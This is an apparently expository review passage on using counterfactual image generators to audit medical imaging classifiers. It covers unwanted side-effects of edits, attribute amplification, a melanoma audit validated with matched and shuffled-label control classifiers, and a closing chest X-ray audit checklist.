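RoentMod's enlarged hearts were an unrequested change that radiologists could see, but other unrequested changes need to be measured. In *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis*, Xia, Sinclair and colleagues changed the size of one structure at a time and measured the others with a separately trained network that outlines each structure.

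On CT images of heart arteries, the researchers requested a different area of soft plaque, the fatty deposit in the artery wall. With the basic generator, the average error in the area of the lumen, the channel that carries blood, was 5.75 mm². The error rose to 12.59 mm² after they fine-tuned the generator with a network that estimates areas from the whole image. When they used outlines for the fine-tuning instead, the error was 6.32 mm².

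They report similar unwanted changes on chest X-rays, but their measurements do not show these changes. When they requested a change to the left lung, fine-tuning with whole-image estimates reduced the error in heart area from 6.7% to 5.7%. The example images show changes outside the lung, which may have affected brightness more than size. An auditor therefore needs a map of all pixel differences as well as measurements of the other structures.

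An unrequested change to an image can reveal a relationship in the training data that the labels do not record. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-guided image generator, on MIMIC-CXR. When they changed the prompt to remove an enlarged heart, the generator also removed the pacemaker but left the other devices in place. The labels mentioned only "support devices", so the generator must have learned from the images that pacemakers and enlarged hearts tend to appear together.

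This finding is plausible, since patients with heart disease often need pacemakers, but the evidence is a few example images. The original prompt also mentioned both an enlarged heart and support devices, while the new one said only that the heart was not enlarged. The method lets the generator fill in whatever a prompt leaves out, so dropping the devices from the prompt may have contributed to the result. A prompt for a normal heart with support devices would test this.

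For an audit, the same behaviour is a fault, and the auditor would need another edit that removes only the pacemaker. The generator's 512 by 512 images suit such edits better than the 192 by 192 images of the older method in the study, where each pixel covers about seven times the area.

### Exaggerated traits

Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* that a generator can exaggerate traits the user left alone. They call this fault attribute amplification. Their generator changes the sex, race or effusion status shown in MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays. They traced the fault to a training step from *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023). In this step, a fixed classifier checks every altered image, and training adjusts the generator until the classifier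 recognises all the listed attributes, including those meant to stay the same.

Suppose the classifier gives a patient's mild effusion a probability of 65%, and the user asks only to change the patient's race. The label for effusion is just "yes", so training rewards a probability close to 100%. With the usual logarithmic loss, making the effusion more obvious and raising its probability to 95% cuts the penalty from 0.43 to 0.05. The generator therefore learns to add fluid even when the user didn't ask for it.

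The solution is to use the classifier's original output, here 65%, as the target for every attribute that should not change. The table gives the AUC for recognising each attribute.

| Images | Race | Sex | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.938 | 0.996 | 0.942 |
| Sex changed, yes-or-no targets | 0.971 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| Sex changed, original outputs as targets | 0.933 | 0.997 | 0.945 |
| Effusion changed, yes-or-no targets | 0.973 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
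| Effusion changed, original outputs as targets | 0.938 | 0.996 | 0.981 |

When an attribute should not have changed, a higher AUC for recognising it in the altered images than in real ones is a warning sign. With yes-or-no targets, changing the patient's sex made effusion easier to recognise, and changing effusion did the same for race.

Xia and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the altered images and tested them on real ones. Classifiers trained to identify sex from the sex-changed images had an AUC of 0.796 for images made with yes-or-no targets and 0.900 for those made with the remedy, compared with 0.996 after training on real images. The images made with yes-or-no targets had nevertheless scored almost perfectly with the evaluator. They may have been too extreme, as the researchers suggest, or may have contained patterns that real patients lack.

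Diffusion models can exaggerate traits without that training step, as Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, showed. At each denoising step, the model estimates the noise once with the requested attributes c and once without any. Guidance then enlarges the difference:

ε = ε(none) + ω · [ε(c) − ε(none)]

Setting ω = 2.5 gives every attribute in c 2.5 times its ordinary influence, including those the user didn't change. In one mammogram, a request to change breast density also added circular skin markers. If a classifier relied on those markers, an auditor would wrongly conclude that it was responding to density.

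To address this, the researchers give the changed attributes a high ω and the others a low one. On MIMIC-CXR, changing sex with ordinary guidance raised the AUC for the other attributes by 10.7 percentage points compared with unguided edits. Separate weights reduced the rise to 0.6 points. The 2024 remedy raised it by 5.7 points in this comparison, so it may be less complete than the first results suggested, although the two studies used different baselines.

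Separate weights protect only the labelled attributes. If nobody labelled chest drains, the generator can still add one along with a collapsed lung. A practical check is to repeat the edit at several strengths and measure the other cues each time.

### Several edits that would flip the same image

Monteiro and colleagues note that one image can have several valid counterfactuals, because it does not contain enough information to determine a single altered version. If fluid hides the bottom of a lung, for example, the lung beneath it could look normal or scarred. A classifier may also have several cues, so either a drain or a collapsed lung could flip the diagnosis. An auditor who sees only the version with the drain may miss the classifier's response to the collapsed lung.

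To look for alternatives, the auditor can start the generator from different random noise, edit different regions, or block the first cue and search again. Different starts help only if the generator produces varied images, unlike the GAN whose outputs were nearly identical. A method that always gives the same answer, such as the one from Kelly and colleagues, is easy to reproduce but won't show alternatives unless someone changes the settings. Their program for finding the pixels responsible for a diagnosis can return several separate sets for one image, but it didn't for their brain and skin images.

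### A melanoma audit with known answers

An audit might give the wrong answer even if every edit looks acceptable. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, tested for this with control classifiers, which are trained either on a known target or on shuffled labels that leave nothing real to learn. If an audit cannot identify the known target, there is little reason to trust its findings about other classifiers.

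The team built a diffusion model with a separate control for each of seven skin features that dermatologists use to assess melanoma. The features include pigment network (a mesh of brown lines), blue-whitish veil, visible blood vessels, irregular pigmentation and signs of regression, where part of the growth has faded. The model produces images of 128 by 128 pixels, and the team trained it on images of 584 melanomas and 8,760 harmless growths. Experts had not labelled these images, so a concept model, a network that scores each feature, supplied the values for each one.

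To test a classifier, the team moved one knob from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the starting noise fixed, and measured the change in the logit. They used four sets of starting values: one from real benign images, one from real melanomas, and an artificial extreme for each class. The images show invented growths and are not edits of patients' photographs.

The generator had a serious colour fault. Between 78.5% and 84.8% of its images of the artificial extremes fell outside the range that covers 99% of real images. The cause was the starting noise, whose average red, green and blue values largely determined the average colour of the finished image (R² = 0.90). The team described the relationship with a linear formula:

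final colour = W · m + b

For each new image, the researchers picked a colour t from the range of real images and solved W · m = t − b for m, the average colour of the noise, where W and b come from test images. They then shifted the noise to that average without changing its pattern. The share of outliers fell to between 6.6% and 13.3%.

The correction matters because changing only the colour moved the melanoma classifiers' logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average. Without it, the audit would mostly have tested the classifiers on colours that never occur in practice.

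The knobs changed more than the features they were named for. A second concept model, trained separately on expert labels, scored the altered images. Four knobs each raised the score for their own feature more than any other knob did. But the pigmentation knob raised the score for blue-whitish veil by 7.2 standard deviations and the score for pigmentation by only 3.2, so a change in the classifier's output when this knob is turned can't be attributed to pigmentation alone.

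### Why the first controls failed

Rahman and colleagues wrote the criteria for passing into their code before the first audit. They had trained two control classifiers, one for pigmentation and one for veil, to separate the top quarter of images for that feature from the bottom quarter. For each classifier, the knob for the feature it was trained on had to produce the largest significant rise in the logit in at least three of the four sets of starting values. A third classifier, trained on shuffled melanoma labels, had to respond less than a quarter as strongly as a typical melanoma classifier.

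The pigmentation control passed in all four sets, and the shuffled-label classifier passed too. The veil control failed in all four, so the audit was invalid by its own rule.

The control was at fault. Veil is rare, and only 41 of 33,126 images scored 0.5 or more for it. The top and bottom quarters differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in blood vessels. The classifier had probably learned mainly to recognise blood vessels and other features that accompany veil. This is consistent with the audit, in which the vessel and pigmentation knobs each raised the logit by 4.9 and the veil knob raised it by 1.2.

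For the next controls, the team paired each image that had a high score for the target feature with a low-scoring one that had the same melanoma label and similar scores for the other six features. Across these pairs, the target differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations and every other feature by at most 0.158. The team trained four classifiers for each of the four features with reliable knobs, and all 16 passed.

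This test was partly circular because the same concept model had labelled the images for both the generator and the controls, so the team repeated it with labels from the second concept model. All 12 controls for pigment network, blood vessels and pigmentation passed. Regression had only 37 pairs, below the minimum of 50, so it remained untested.

The result is better counted as success for three features than as 12 separate successes, because the four classifiers for each feature shared the same image pairs. Both concept models also learned from the same expert-labelled images, so they could share errors. The team fixed each new rule before running the test, but they chose the matched design after seeing the first design fail.

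### Concept activation vectors

The same controls can test other explanation methods. A concept activation vector represents a named feature as a direction in a classifier's internal numbers, without altering any image. To find one, a researcher:

1. collects some images with the feature and some random ones;
2. records the numbers that a chosen layer of the classifier computes for each image;
3. fits a linear rule that separates the two groups, and uses its weights as the vector v;
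4. calculates g · v for each test image, where g is the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's numbers.

If g · v is positive, moving the layer's numbers a little towards the feature would raise the logit. The final score is the share of test images with a positive g · v. Researchers compare it with scores for vectors made from random groups of images.

This method identified the target in 11 of the 16 matched controls, while the image-based audit identified it in all 16. It failed for all four vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and for one of the other pigmentation controls. A version from a public software library failed on all three controls the team tried.

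Part of the problem was the choice of layer. In two of the network types, only averaging and a weighted sum follow the last layer the team examined, so g is the same for every image. If g · v is 0.001, every image counts as positive and the score is 1, but at −0.001 the score is 0, so a tiny difference can look like a complete reversal. Other layers or other ways of computing the vectors might work better.

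The method also passed the faulty veil control. The images that defined "veil" for the vector were chosen using the same misleading scores as the control, so the vector and the control contained the same accompanying features.

### Why a significant response is not enough

After the team divided each response by the standard deviation of that classifier's logits on real images, the single shuffled-label classifier's largest response was 47% of the melanoma classifiers' typical response, well above the limit of 25%. Without this adjustment the ratio was only 2.3%, which had seemed reassuring. But the shuffled-label classifier's logits also barely varied on real images, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers.

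They then trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels. Across all 18, 13% of the tests showed a significant rise in the logit, when chance alone should produce at most 2.5%. Four of these classifiers would have counted as pigmentation detectors, and one as a pigment-network detector, under the rule the team had used for the matched controls.

These responses are real, but they do not show that a classifier learned a sign of disease. Any network will react somewhat when an image gets darker. If the logit rises by 0.01 in all 64 pairs of images, the rise is highly statistically significant, even if it is unimportant. The test shows only that this network reacts consistently, not that it reacts more than a network with nothing to learn would.

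Rahman and colleagues therefore propose a standardised margin:

margin = (effect of the target knob − largest effect of another knob) / standard deviation of the logits

All 16 matched controls for pigment network and blood vessels had larger margins than any shuffled-label classifier, as did seven of the eight for pigmentation. The regression controls had margins close to zero, so their earlier passes were weak evidence. The team devised this measure after seeing the results, and it still needs testing on new controls.

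The audit's main finding held up fairly well. Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on the ISIC 2020 collection, by 3.12 on average, and in all six trained on another collection. The average effect was 1.01 standard deviations for the six original classifiers, compared with 0.23 for those trained on shuffled labels. With only 18 shuffled-label classifiers, though, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053. The effect of regression did not replicate in the second collection.

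A knob's side effects can hide a cue, as the findings for blood vessels show. Turning up the vessel knob raised the logit of the original six by only 0.29 on average. In a later analysis, the change in vessels added 0.40 to 1.25, while unintended changes in other features took away 0.12 to 0.77. That analysis explained at most 29% of the variation in the logits, so the exact split is uncertain. No dermatologist examined the images, and the melanoma classifiers poorly separated generated melanomas from generated benign growths (AUC 0.63 to 0.68).

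### A checklist for a chest X-ray audit

A chest X-ray version of the matched controls could pair images that show a drain with images that don't, matching them for pneumothorax, view and other devices. A classifier trained to tell the two groups apart should respond more to edits to the drain than to edits to the lung.

| Step | Check | Warning sign | Shown on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down in advance which results would make the audit fail | The pass mark changes after the results are in | Skin images only |
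| 2 | Make null edits of the hospital's own images and run the classifier on them | The logit moves nearly as much as after a real edit | Chest X-rays |
| 3 | Confirm that the cue changed, using evaluators that had no part in training the tool | Evaluators disagree, or a radiologist still sees the cue | Chest X-rays |
| 4 | Measure the other findings, devices and view before and after the edit | An unrequested cue changes too | Chest X-rays |
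| 5 | Repeat the edit at several strengths | Other traits become more obvious as the strength rises | Chest X-rays and mammograms |
| 6 | Block the first cue and search for another edit | A different change also flips the diagnosis | Chest X-rays with a planted dot |
| 7 | Audit classifiers trained on planted shortcuts of known strength | The measured effect does not grow with the shortcut | Chest X-rays |
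| 8 | Audit classifiers trained on matched pairs for a real cue, then repeat with labels from a second source | The audit identifies the wrong cue | Skin images only |
| 9 | Audit many classifiers trained on shuffled labels, and divide each effect by the standard deviation of that classifier's logits | The hospital's classifier responds no more than they do | Skin images only |
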